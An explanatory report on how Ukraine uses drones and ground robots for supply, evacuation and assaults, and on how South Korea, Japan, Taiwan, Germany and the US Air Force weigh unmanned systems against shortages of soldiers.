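Drones took over reconnaissance first. Ukrainian troops began the war using cheap commercial drones as flying cameras, and soon fitted them with explosives, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026). Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024. By the end of 2025, officials credited drones with more than 80 percent of the enemy targets their forces destroyed, The Cipher Brief reports. In September 2026 Fedorov, who had left office after years of promoting the drone programme, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 percent and called for an "Army of Robots" (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). The two percentages measure different things, because a strike doesn't always destroy its target.

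People flew most of those drones by hand. Of the nearly two million that Ukraine built in 2024, its forces bought 10,000 with AI features, about half a percent. The drones also replaced artillery shells, which Ukraine was rationing in the winter of 2023 to 2024, so the shortage of soldiers explains only part of why drones spread.

Russia had drones too, and by late 2023 they attacked almost any vehicle that moved near the front line. The danger zone later grew to 10 or 20 kilometres deep, partly because of Russian drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and cannot be jammed. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how supplies that once arrived by truck had to be moved to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Some soldiers had to walk up to 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Ground robots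 took over this last stretch, along with heavy aerial drones, which now bring some positions almost all their food, water and ammunition.

The number of ground-robot missions has grown about tenfold in a year:

| Month | Ground-robot missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| April 2026 | 11,028 |
| July 2026 | 19,969 |
| August 2026 | more than 25,000 |
| October 2026 | 31,398 |

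The November figure comes from Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, as reported in *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026). The Ministry of Defence published the monthly counts from January to July in *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) and the August count in a later announcement, *Robots at work* (2026). *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) gives the ministry's total for October, which works out at about a thousand missions a day.

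The vast majority of these missions are simple supply runs, Farrell writes. A more exact national figure is hard to give because the ministry has described its mission counts inconsistently. It called January's total "combat and logistics" in *Over 7,000 missions in January*, but in August it called all the missions "logistics and evacuation". The best breakdown comes from the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion just for ground robots. Bidochko reports that about 95 percent of the brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles* that Tencore, one of the largest manufacturers, also says "a very small number" of its robots fight.

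Part of the growth may come from better record-keeping, because units earn points for every mission they log in the army's Delta software and can exchange them for new equipment. But better logging probably doesn't explain all of it, since deliveries of the robots have also risen steeply. Ukrainian industry delivered 2,000 to frontline units in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. By the summer, the ministry had contracted more than 22,000 for 2026. The number of military units using them rose from 117 in January to 230 in May.

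Several units now depend on robots for most of their supplies. The 3rd Assault Brigade moved 30 tons by robot in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. In November 2026 a battalion commander, Andrii Kupriianov, estimated that robots handled about 80 percent of frontline logistics for the Third Army Corps, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* (2026) reports that the ministry wants robots to handle all logistics along the front.

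The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares one month's robot deliveries of 200 tonnes to 10,000 soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each. The brigade would need far fewer than 10,000 soldiers to carry that load, because each could make many trips in a month. The robots also take up an operator's time. One unit used a single Termit robot for 18 trips in a month, and it was moving for 88.5 hours in total, or almost five hours a trip. The main gain is that the operator is no longer walking under Russian drones during those hours.

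### Evacuating the wounded

Robots took over evacuation more slowly. Evacuation by robot was "sporadic" in mid-2025, Fedorov said, and early in 2026 robots were still bringing out only dozens of wounded soldiers a month. By September, the 3rd Assault Brigade reported that robots did all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and the dead.

Evacuating a wounded soldier by robot is harder than delivering water, because the crew can't send a replacement if the robot breaks down. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a Bizon robot about 12 kilometres each way to collect a wounded soldier. An FPV drone hit the robot and the operators briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. The round trip took 12 hours, which is slower than walking. In another case, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33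 days. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots on the way to him, and the seventh brought him back alive.

Bidochko defends losing seven robots to evacuate one man because the alternative was to send one stretcher team after another over the same ground. The exchange makes sense for an army that cannot replace the man, or the four who would have carried him, even if it would make little sense judged by equipment losses alone. In 2024, the Ukrainian General Staff used a model to estimate that systematic use of ground robots could cut casualties in the units they support by up to 30 percent. This forecast assumed the conditions of this war, with static lines and supply routes that are used repeatedly.

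### A robot in a trench for 45 days

Late in 2025 the Third Army Corps announced that a single ground robot with a machine gun had held a frontline position for 45 days. "Only the UGV [unmanned ground vehicle] system was present at the position," said Mykola Zinkevych, an officer in the corps. An operator controlled the robot remotely, and it needed maintenance and more ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all.

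This was an official claim about one robot in one place. It does show that a machine can keep a gun pointed at a route for weeks, a job that exhausts soldiers and often kills them. Whether that counts as holding ground depends on what the Russians tried. The robot's machine gun can stop a few men crossing a field, but the robot can't detect men who have come round behind it or repair its trench.

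Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the corps, expects much more. He has argued that units that make full use of robots could need up to 30 percent fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026, and perhaps 80 percent fewer later. His own corps has adopted robots more extensively than almost any other formation, so he knows the subject well but has a reputation to protect. October's reports of half-empty units do not disprove his forecast, since a unit can need fewer infantrymen and still be short of them.

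### Attacks without infantry

The unmanned attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 was a raid. It destroyed the Russian positions, but the surviving robots drove back behind Ukrainian lines instead of occupying the ground.

On 13 April 2026 Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had for the first time captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Russians there surrendered, and no Ukrainian died or was wounded. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) lists seven types of ground robot that took part. In a smaller operation near Lyman in January, three Russian soldiers had surrendered to a remotely controlled robot. If the defenders in either case had stayed in a cellar, the operators could have attacked the building, as the 3rd Assault Brigade did in January with a robot carrying 12 anti-tank mines, but would have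 had no good way to find out who was still alive inside.

Ukraine has also sent a robot on a raid in place of soldiers. In August 2024, commandos from five units of Ukrainian military intelligence crossed the Black Sea to attack the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-occupied strip of land. In July 2026, an unmanned boat carried a ground robot there, and the robot drove ashore and opened fire with a machine gun. The later raid risked no Ukrainian lives, but it was a much smaller attack than the commando landing.

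The largest test came that autumn with Operation Vivaldi, a series of attacks by the Third Army Corps near Lyman. The corps says that it regained 277 square kilometres and 16 settlements in four phases. It announced the last phase on 14 October. Reuters could not verify the Ukrainian accounts of the fighting, though independent analysts of public footage recorded territorial changes. Commanders directed many of the drones and other unmanned systems through a satellite network. Kupriianov described one method in which a large bomber drone dropped a small ground robot packed with explosives behind Russian positions.

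But Vivaldi still used infantry. The ground robots broke through Russian lines, disrupted the defences and cleared the way for soldiers, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026). This model is more useful to a short-handed army than the all-robot attacks, because machines take the most dangerous part of the assault and soldiers do the part that machines do badly. Christopher Tuck, a military scholar at King's College London, called the result a local operational success and not a decisive change in the war. The 277 square kilometres are less than 0.3 percent of the Ukrainian territory that Russia occupies.

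### Why robots cannot yet replace infantry

Terrain is a major limit on ground robots. Most have wheels or tracks, which are cheap and easy to repair but can't cross some obstacles that infantry can climb, jump or wade across. RAND, in *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), therefore expects robots to have their greatest effect in support roles for the foreseeable future. Supply runs mostly follow routes that the operator already knows, while assaults target positions that the enemy has chosen because they are hard to reach.

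Even familiar routes are difficult for ground robots. A Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions four out of five never arrive. In late 2025, Tencore's chief executive said one brigade was losing two to five a day. At that rate, the brigade would lose about 700 to 1,800 a year, out of the 22,000 that Ukraine had contracted for its entire military by the summer of 2026. Armour would help the robots survive, but it adds weight, heat and cost, and Ukraine has mostly chosen to accept the losses and replace the robots quickly.

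The operator also needs an unbroken connection to the robot. Manufacturers designed many early robots for a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run for 15 to 20 kilometres through the danger zone. Trees, buildings and folds in the ground block radio signals, cables snap, and Starlink often cannot carry continuous video from an armed robot even without interference. A robot that loses its connection in a crater usually stays there. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence ministry, said in May 2026 that connectivity was the main limit on using ground robots, ahead of hardware.

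More autonomy would help with this, but driving across a battlefield is at least as hard for software as driving through a city. So far, most "autonomous" ground robots follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles, and some mark possible enemies on the operator's screen. The chief executive of Ark Robotics, a manufacturer, estimates that at most 1 percent of the technological systems in combat are truly autonomous. Each additional drone generally still requires another operator, and according to RAND, ground robots do not drastically reduce the number of personnel needed either.

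Soldiers are hardest to replace with machines when the front line is porous. Small groups of Russians slip between Ukrainian positions and hide in towns, where two-person Ukrainian scout teams still search for them room by room. The scouts have to tell a Russian soldier from a civilian in a dark basement, take prisoners, and stay so that the next group can't move in. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded Ukraine's armed forces until 2024, accepts that robots already take some people off the front line and reduce casualties, but he says current technology cannot replace humans at scale.

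Ukraine has also had too few troops to fully exploit the advantages its drones created, the Associated Press found. A deputy commander near Pokrovsk said his battalion barely had enough people and equipment to hold its sector, and that advancing would mean heavier losses. Drones can open a gap in the Russian line, but without reserves Ukraine has to take soldiers from elsewhere to fill it. Units that nobody can relieve become exhausted and suffer more casualties, according to Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, and those casualties make the shortage worse.

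### Russia has more soldiers and spends them faster

Russia has roughly 140 million people to Ukraine's 39 million. It has recruited soldiers mainly by offering them money, including signing bonuses worth several years' pay in poorer regions. It has also recruited prisoners and foreigners, and North Korea sent troops to fight in Russia's Kursk region. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said that more than 400,000 people signed military contracts in 2025. The Ukrainian General Staff counted a little over 400,000 Russians killed and wounded in the same year. Both governments have reason to exaggerate, but if the figures are roughly right, Russia recruited about as many people as it lost.

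Ukraine is trying to push those losses beyond what Russia can replace. In February 2026 Fedorov said that Russia was losing 156 soldiers for every square kilometre it took in the Donetsk region, and he set a target of more than 200, "a level of losses at which further advance becomes impossible". Ukraine relies mainly on drones to reach that target, and it also uses them to cope with its own shortage of soldiers.

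By November Ukraine was claiming record Russian losses of 22,880 in ten days, according to *Russia Just Lost Nearly 23,000 Troops in 10 Days*, from the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, which also accuses the Kremlin of stepping up a covert mobilisation. Those losses average almost 2,300 a day, about twice the rate at which Russia signed up contract soldiers in 2025. The count is Ukraine's own and covers only a short period, and many of the wounded will return to duty. But if losses stayed at that level for months, Russia would have to find many more recruits, attack less or replace more of its infantry with machines.

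Russia has so far used ground robots less than Ukraine has. Bidochko counts at least 32 documented models of Russian ground robot, 20 of them with confirmed use in combat, but says that Russia runs far fewer missions than Ukraine. Russian use did rise sharply in the winter of 2025, and Russian engineers are working on robots that carry FPV drones forward and launch them. One would expect this difference between the countries if a shortage of soldiers drives the use of ground robots. But Ukraine also has more than 200 companies making the robots and a points system that rewards units for using them, and Russia might lack these advantages even if it were equally short of soldiers.

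The two sides are much more evenly matched in the air. Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, hunts Ukrainian drone crews, vehicles and antennas well behind the front, and its pressure in the Kursk region contributed to Ukraine's withdrawal. Russia also fields the V2U, the attack drone that reportedly finds and chooses its own targets. Although Russia has more soldiers, it seems to be at least level with Ukraine in autonomous target selection, and possibly ahead.

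## How are countries with shrinking populations replacing soldiers?

South Korea is not at war, so it has years to prepare before its shortage of soldiers is at its worst. Its fertility rate in 2024 was the lowest in the world, at 0.75 children per woman. The government plans smaller armed forces and wants to use AI for much of the surveillance on the border with North Korea. Japan, Taiwan and Germany are also short of military personnel and buying unmanned weapons, but their governments give different reasons for the purchases.

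### South Korea's missing conscripts

South Korea's armed forces had about 690,000 active members in the early 2000s, according to *South Korea's birth rate battles erode its military might* (Siow). Defence ministry figures put the total at 563,000 in 2019 and 450,000 in July 2025. *South Korean military faces manpower crisis as birthrate plummets* (Muzaffar, 2025) reports that the July figure is 50,000 fewer than the ministry thinks it needs, and that the forces also lack 21,000 non-commissioned officers. North Korea has an estimated 1.3 million active troops.

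More than half of the fall since 2019 was deliberate. In 2018 the government decided to cut the forces to 500,000 by 2022, partly because of falling births, and to shorten army service from 21 months to 18. The further drop to 450,000 was not deliberate, and it came earlier than expected. *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (Yi, 2026) reports that the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), a state-funded think tank, predicted in 2023 that the forces would not shrink to that size until 2033. The defence ministry now expects about 350,000 active troops by 2040.

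In 2026 Ahn Gyu-back, then South Korea's defence minister, said the number of conscripts would fall from 220,000 to about 160,000. He based this on 118,000 births in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage*. He must have meant boys, since the country had about 230,000 births that year. If nine in ten of those boys serve for a year and a half, about 159,000 (118,000 × 0.9 × 1.5) will be in uniform at any time, which matches his figure.

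By the same calculation, the number of conscripts depends heavily on the length of service. Returning to 21 months would add about 27,000. President Lee Jae Myung instead wants to offer a choice between 10 months as an ordinary conscript and 36 months as a better-paid NCO. If everyone chose 10 months, the forces would have only about 88,500 conscripts. The ministry is reluctant to shorten service. It would rather recruit 50,000 skilled NCOs to operate advanced weapons and raise the share of career personnel from 40 to 63 percent by 2040. But Yi reports that too few young people apply for junior NCO posts even now.

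### Replacing 16,000 border guards

The general outpost (GOP) is a line of fences and guard posts along the southern edge of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the four-kilometre-wide strip between the two Koreas. In April 2026 Ahn announced that the number of soldiers guarding it would fall from 22,000 to 6,000, with AI surveillance replacing the rest. He said it had become "physically impossible" to keep hundreds of thousands of troops along the fences (Stars and Stripes, 2026). After criticism, he added that the cut would come in phases up to 2040, according to TASS's *South Korea to pivot to AI border surveillance amid baby shortage*.

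The army has since made a plan for staffing the remaining guard posts. Brigades from front-line divisions now take turns guarding the fence. Hwang (2026), in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*, reports that the 5th and 22nd Infantry Divisions will each get a dedicated guard unit in October 2027, and that larger guard brigades will follow if these work. Combat units behind the fence would then have more time to train. Kang Shin-chul, who had replaced Ahn as minister by November, as Park (2026) reports in *ROK military has upper hand but North Korea is closing gap*, has to carry out the plan.

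Machines would mainly take over surveillance. Software already analyses camera footage from front-line units such as the 22nd Division (Choi, *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, 2026). In 2021, South Korea's military also ordered surveillance robots that run on rails along the border, under a $2.5 million contract (Defense One, *South Korea to Add Robots-on-Rails and AI Surveillance to DMZ Border*, 2021). Under the army's wider plans, software would identify a possible threat, follow it, predict when it will arrive and share that information with other units. People would still respond under Ahn's plan, which pairs the cameras with mobile units that go to the scene of an incident.

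As announced, then, the border plan automates detection and leaves the decision to fire with soldiers. The longer-term policy is less clear. A 2022 plan, *6대 국방운영중점 추진계획*, from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, sets out three stages of military AI:

| Stage | Dates | What the AI does | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial autonomy | To 2023 | Recognises | Surveillance, including the border |
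| Semi-autonomy | To 2027 | Recognises and judges | Combat systems, such as unmanned vehicles and boats |
| Full autonomy | From 2028 | Recognises, judges and decides | Command and control |

The plan's example for the "full autonomy" stage is software that supports a commander's decisions, rather than a weapon that fires by itself, so the commander presumably still decides. The plan does not cover how a second-stage combat vehicle would work with a third-stage command system, and an army could connect them in a way that leaves a person little to do.

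South Korean officials openly cite a shortage of people as a reason for adopting military robots and unmanned systems. The Ministry of National Defense promises in *「Defense Innovation 4.0」Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology* to "resolve the problem of manpower shortage" with a smaller force built around manned and unmanned systems. Hwang (2026) reports in *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support* that the Army Logistics Command has commissioned a study of robots for supply, maintenance and medical units, and calls them "a key means of addressing personnel shortages".

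South Korea's AI border cameras also stem from a security failure. In February 2021 a North Korean man came ashore and crawled through a drainage pipe under the coastal fence. Defense Mirror's *S Korea to Install AI Based Security Systems to Curb Border Defection* reports that military cameras filmed him ten times and that soldiers on duty missed him eight times, even though alarms sounded. The military dismissed the divisional commander and chose his division for the first trial of AI monitoring, according to NK News' *South Korea to install AI system at border after security breach embarrassment*. Better software might reduce the number of false alarms, which lead guards to ignore real ones. That would be useful even if the army had plenty of conscripts.

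Danger is another reason to replace soldiers with machines. In September 2026, a North Korean mine injured three South Korean soldiers inside the DMZ, and the army's chief of staff, Kim Kyu-ha, proposed sending robots and drones instead of soldiers. *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026) reports that Kim was also cautious about the idea, because the armistice restricts what either side may do there and a stray robot could cross into North Korea and cause an incident.

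The border plan would free 16,000 soldiers, but the active force is set to lose about 100,000 by 2040. Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Gyu-baek* reports that Ahn wanted to keep a total force of 500,000 by adding 150,000 civilian employees, contractors and reservists to the 350,000 active troops. Not all of the 150,000 would be new, since the ministry already had about 45,000 civilian employees in 2022. Even so, South Korea's plan relies much more on moving soldiers' work to civilians than on moving it to machines.

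Even replacing 16,000 guards may be difficult because the military lacks computer chips. It estimates that it needs 50,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI software, and has around 500. Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* reports that it also has nowhere to put many more. However, the estimate covers all of the military's AI, and recognising a person on a video feed takes far less computing power than most of what the ministry plans. The shortage therefore casts more doubt on the later stages of the 2022 plan than on smarter cameras.

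### The SGR-A1 and the decision to fire

South Korea put an armed robot on this border long before it had AI cameras there. In 2006 Samsung Techwin, then the Samsung group's defence company, unveiled the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun that cost about $200,000. It had day and night cameras, a laser rangefinder and software that could detect and track a moving person. The gun could challenge an intruder through a loudspeaker and check the password they spoke, then sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or fire a machine gun. The military tested some along the DMZ in 2010. StrategyPage's *Korea* (2026) probably refers to these when it mentions the unmanned guard towers of 16 years ago.

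Nobody outside the programme has settled whether the gun could fire without a person. A Samsung engineer told the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that a human should make the final decision to shoot, but the magazine also reported that the robot had an automatic mode in which it could make that decision itself. In 2010 a company spokesman denied this, saying that the robots could watch automatically but could not automatically fire at the people they detected. Firlej and Taeihagh classify the gun as unable to fire on its own, which matches the spokesman's account.

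Both accounts could be true, because Samsung may have built an automatic mode that the army did not buy or did not switch on. A rival company's experience makes this plausible. Engineers at DoDAAM, which makes a larger gun turret called the Super aEgis II, told the BBC in 2015 that their original version could fire automatically. Customers asked for safeguards, so the company added a password that an operator has to enter before the turret can shoot. A later buyer could ask the company to remove it. The working description that states agreed in Geneva in 2026 depends on what a weapon can do, so an SGR-A1 with an automatic mode would count as an autonomous weapon even if the army always kept a soldier at the trigger.

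The man in the drainage pipe was defecting, and other North Koreans, including soldiers, have crossed the DMZ to surrender. People who defend automatic fire on this border usually overlook such cases when they argue that anyone walking in the DMZ is an enemy because civilians may not enter it. A gun that treats every moving person as a target would kill some people South Korea wants to let in.

The SGR-A1 sentry gun did little to reduce the number of guards, since the outposts still had 22,000 in 2026. With a soldier approving each shot, the gun still needs people at the controls and others to load and repair it. Cameras may replace more guards because nobody needs to bring them ammunition.

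### Half a million "drone warriors"

South Korea's best-known drone programme does not reduce the number of soldiers it needs. In September 2025 the defence ministry announced that it would train "500,000 drone warriors", which in practice means teaching every conscript to use a drone. Choi's paper mistakenly gives the figure as 500,000 drones. The target is larger than the whole active force, so the military will need several intakes of conscripts to reach it.

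South Korea plans to produce about one drone for every eight people it trains. In June 2026 Ahn said that the military would produce 110,000 drones by 2029, but his ministry soon corrected this to about 60,000, according to a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat, *SKorea Says to Train 500,000 'Drone Warriors' to Counter NKorea* (2026). Ahn wants soldiers to treat the drone as a "second personal weapon", like a rifle. An infantry platoon would still need as many soldiers under this approach, but each could see and hit targets much further away.

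Ahn's reasons were North Korea's drones and the lessons of Ukraine and the Middle East. In the last paragraph of the Reuters report, the reporter mentions South Korea's falling population but does not attribute the point to the minister. The two South Korean programmes therefore have different official motives, and the drone warriors are not evidence that a lack of recruits leads countries to use drones.

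Short service weakens the programme because a conscript who learns to fly a drone in the third month leaves in the eighteenth, or in the tenth if President Lee gets the shorter term he wants. The military keeps some of that skill because former conscripts spend years in the reserves, but drones and jammers change so quickly that reservists would need regular retraining. Professional NCOs would keep their skills longer, if the ministry can recruit them. The ministry also wants to buy swarm software, which would let one trained person do more and could eventually move the programme toward greater autonomy.

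South Korea replaced its Drone Operations Command with a Defense Drone Agency on 2 November 2026, according to Park (2026), in *Seoul launches new drone development agency to counter North Korean advances*. The government had dismantled the old command after prosecutors alleged that former president Yoon Suk Yeol used a drone incursion into North Korea to help justify martial law. The new agency develops drones and supports the units that fly them, while each service runs its own missions. More commanders will therefore have drones and have to decide when to use them.

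### Japan, Taiwan and Germany

Japan has no conscription, so a smaller generation directly reduces the number of potential recruits. In the year to March 2024, the Self-Defense Forces sought almost 20,000 recruits and found about 10,000, the worst result in their history. A year later they had roughly 220,000 members for 247,000 posts. The government has raised pay and the maximum age for recruits, but it still competes with private employers for the same young people.

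Japan uses machinery to reduce the number of sailors its ships need. The new Mogami-class frigates sail with about 90 sailors, around half the crew of an older destroyer, and the defence ministry cites a shortage of sailors as a reason. The American littoral combat ship was also meant to need fewer sailors, but its crews later grew. Japan's 2022 defence strategy calls for unmanned and labour-saving equipment because the population is shrinking.

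Japan's reasons for building an unmanned coastal defence go beyond a shortage of soldiers. The government budgeted about 100 billion yen in 2026 for SHIELD, a system that is meant to combine large numbers of air, surface and underwater drones by March 2028. The drones would find and attack ships approaching Japan's south-western islands. The defence ministry stresses that such drones are cheap, quick to obtain in large numbers and keep its own people out of danger. The islands are long, scattered and close to Taiwan, and Japan would struggle to garrison all of them even if every military post were filled.

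In Taiwan, the number of volunteers in the armed forces fell from almost 165,000 in 2021 to about 153,000 in mid-2024, and many combat units had less than 80 percent of their authorised strength. The government responded mainly by extending compulsory service from four months to a year, starting in January 2024. In November 2025 it also proposed a special defence budget of about $40 billion, which included some 200,000 drones. Officials describe these as asymmetric weapons, meaning cheap ones that can destroy the expensive ships and aircraft of a much larger attacker. Taiwan would want them even if its units were fully staffed, because it could not match the number of China's soldiers or ships. Outside analysts often link the drones to Taiwan's birth rate, which is a reasonable inference but not the government's main argument.

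Germany has had more deaths than births every year since 1972, and only immigration has kept its population from shrinking for most of that time. Its armed forces had about 184,000 soldiers at the end of 2025. The government wants 260,000 by the mid-2030s, so the shortage comes from a larger target as well as a lack of recruits. Since January 2026, men turning 18 have had to complete a questionnaire about serving, though service remains voluntary unless parliament decides otherwise. Early in 2026, parliament's budget committee approved large orders for attack drones from two German companies, Helsing and Stark, which will go first to the brigade Germany is setting up in Lithuania. The government gives Russia as the reason for the purchase, and it plans to enlarge the army as well as equip it with drones.

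| Programme | What happens to the number of soldiers | Main official reasons | Is shortage a stated motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: border surveillance | 22,000 guards fall to 6,000 | Falling births, better detection | Yes |
| South Korea: drone warriors | Every conscript gets extra training | North Korea, recent wars | No, reporters add it |
| Japan: smaller ship crews | About half as many sailors per ship | Lack of sailors, cost | Yes |
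| Japan: SHIELD | No announced cut | Speed, price, fewer casualties | Partly, through general strategy |
| Taiwan: attack drones | Longer conscription | China's larger forces | Mostly outsiders' inference |
| Germany: attack drones | Planned growth to 260,000 | Russia | Mostly outsiders' inference |

Officials are most willing to cite a personnel shortage when machines take over routine work, such as watching a fence or helping to run a ship. When they discuss attack drones, they talk about the enemy instead. This may be tact, since a defence minister gains little by telling an adversary that the country's forces are short of people. But the purchases follow the same pattern. Only South Korea's border surveillance and Japan's smaller ship crews come with a planned cut in personnel, and none of the attack drones do.

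### The Gaza border on 7 October 2023

Israel had already built the kind of frontier that South Korea is planning. In 2021 it completed a barrier about 65 kilometres long around Gaza, for about $1.1 billion. The barrier had a fence more than six metres high, an underground wall with sensors to detect tunnels, and a line of radars and cameras. Turrets with remotely operated machine guns, which Israelis call "sees-shoots", stood along the fence. Soldiers in control rooms several kilometres from the guns, most of them young women doing their military service, watched screens and could fire once a commander had approved it.

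Israel designed this system to detect small groups at the fence and stop them there, or at least delay them until troops arrived. On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked the system before it attacked the soldiers. Under cover of thousands of rockets, small drones dropped explosives on cameras, gun turrets and communications towers, while snipers shot out other cameras. The New York Times reported that week that the cameras and guns relied on those towers to send and receive signals. Once the towers failed, operators could not see the fence or fire the guns that were still intact. Attackers then broke through in dozens of places with explosives and bulldozers.

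The army later counted fewer than 800 soldiers defending the border and more than 5,000 attackers who crossed it during the day. The attackers overran the Nahal Oz base, where many of the camera operators worked, killing more than 50 soldiers and taking others hostage. About 1,200 people died in Israel, most of them civilians. With the local headquarters also under attack, the army took hours to understand how large the assault was and to bring in enough troops.

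The army's own inquiries, published in February 2025, mostly blamed people's assumptions. Intelligence officers believed that Hamas did not want a major war. They had obtained a Hamas plan for a very similar attack but judged it unrealistic. The army expected a warning before any large attack, so it had never prepared the border forces for a surprise one. But the inquiries also criticised the army's reliance on the barrier, which had encouraged commanders to keep few soldiers behind it. In November 2025 a panel led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed the inquiries and again pointed to a false picture of Hamas and to failures that went back years.

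Israel did not have a manpower shortage like South Korea's when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, and it called up about 300,000 reservists within days. It had few soldiers at the Gaza fence because it was a holiday, commanders thought the risk was low, and they wanted troops in the West Bank. The attack is therefore evidence of what happens to a thinly guarded border, whatever the reason for having few soldiers there. It does not show that guns able to fire by themselves would have held the border. Such guns would have kept working after the towers failed, but not after a drone had bombed their turrets. Crowds of Palestinians had protested at the same fence in the weeks before the attack, and automatic guns might well have fired on them.

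Critics have already compared South Korea's border with Gaza's. Koo (2026), in the newspaper column *Even in the AI era, a strong military is essential*, points out that North Korea is far stronger than Hamas. The density of guards is also a concern. The border is about 250 kilometres long, so 6,000 guards would mean roughly 24 per kilometre, compared with 88 today and about 12 on the Gaza border on the morning of Hamas's attack. Guards also need to sleep, so perhaps a third of the 24 would be on duty at once.

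Geography helps South Korea, though. The nearest Israeli villages were a short walk from the fence, whereas an attacker in Korea must first cross a mined strip several kilometres wide, often in mountains, and then faces whole divisions behind the outposts. If the new guard units give those divisions more time to train, the second line could become stronger even as the first thins. The divisions would still need to learn of an attack after the cameras and their links had stopped working, and to reach the fence in time. Koo accepts that AI surveillance should expand, but wants the army to secure the routes for those reinforcements before it removes the guards.

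## Do unmanned weapons need fewer people?

South Korea expects AI cameras to free 16,000 border guards, but people will still have to check the alarms, repair the cameras and update the software. Armed drones often reduce staffing less than they appear to, because the pilot is only one of many people a drone depends on. Software has so far replaced pilots more easily than the people who arm, repair and supply the aircraft.

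### The people behind a Reaper patrol

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large American drone that can circle for many hours and fire missiles. A pilot flies it, and a sensor operator controls its cameras. The US Air Force measures its drone operations in patrols, each of which keeps one aircraft over an area day and night. Creech Air Force Base's *Top 10 RPA myths busted* says each patrol takes nearly 200 people, and it calls the idea that these aircraft need less manpower a myth. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives about 170 for the Reaper and its predecessor, the Predator. The RUSI commentary *One Operator, Many Platforms* gives 150 to 200 for older types of drone.

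People from more than 30 Air Force career fields operate or maintain Predator and Reaper drones, according to Clausen in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*. A crew near the war zone handles take-off and landing, and a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission. Planners arrange the airspace and ground stations, an intelligence analyst briefs the crew on the terrain and the armed groups there, and forecasters check the weather.

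In November 2015 the Air Force set a minimum of ten flight crews per patrol. Dividing the 168 hours in a week among ten crews gives each about 17 hours at the controls, and each crew needs the rest of its working time for briefings, training and leave. The ten crews total 20 people, about a tenth of the people a patrol needs. If software did all of their work, the patrol would still need at least 150 people.

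The Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone, already does much of its own flying, and its pilot directs it with a keyboard and mouse. But one Global Hawk patrol took about 260 people, about 160 of them imagery analysts. An Air Force spokesman warned against comparing this number directly with the Reaper's, since the Global Hawk collects far more information. People have to examine that information, so software that sorts images could reduce staffing much more than software that flies the aircraft.

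The blog Navy Matters (2018) goes too far in concluding that drones need seven times as many people as crewed aircraft. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AETC Working to Reduce Number of Airmen Required to Fly RPAs*, Lieutenant General Steven Kwast, the head of the Air Force's training command, blames the shortage of drone crews on the ten people it takes to fly one unmanned aircraft. He puts the ratio in crewed aviation at about 1.5 people per aircraft. But that ratio can't include mechanics, and a fighter pilot flies for a few hours at a time, while the drone crews keep an aircraft in the air all week. A fighter squadron that had to do the same would need far more than 1.5 pilots per aircraft.

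### The American pilot shortage

The number of drone patrols rose from 33 in 2008 to 65 by 2015, and the Air Force could not train crews fast enough. *Air Force* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the service had left out some of the crews' tasks when it calculated how many pilots it needed. Pilots therefore had too little time to train. A year later, GAO checked a sample of training records and found that only 35 percent of the drone pilots had completed the training for all their missions, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

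Hiring more pilots barely narrowed the gap. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), the Air Force had 908 drone pilots for 1,168 funded posts in August 2015, a shortfall of 22 percent. By September 2019 the number of pilots had grown 45 percent to 1,320, but the number of posts had grown to 1,652, so the shortfall was still 20 percent. The shortfall in sensor operators grew from under 10 percent in 2016 to 28 percent. The Air Force was adding posts partly so that squadrons could rotate between combat and training, after years of combat without a break.

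A Reaper crew needs about a year of training before it is ready for combat. C4ISRNET's *Air Force doesn’t have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020) reports that Air Combat Command expected to replace 30 percent of its drone pilots every year. At that rate, a force of 1,320 would need about 400 new pilots a year to stay the same size. The main training school had based its number of instructor posts on a course of 49 training days, although the course had since grown to 83, and it could not fill even those posts. Officials temporarily shortened the training.

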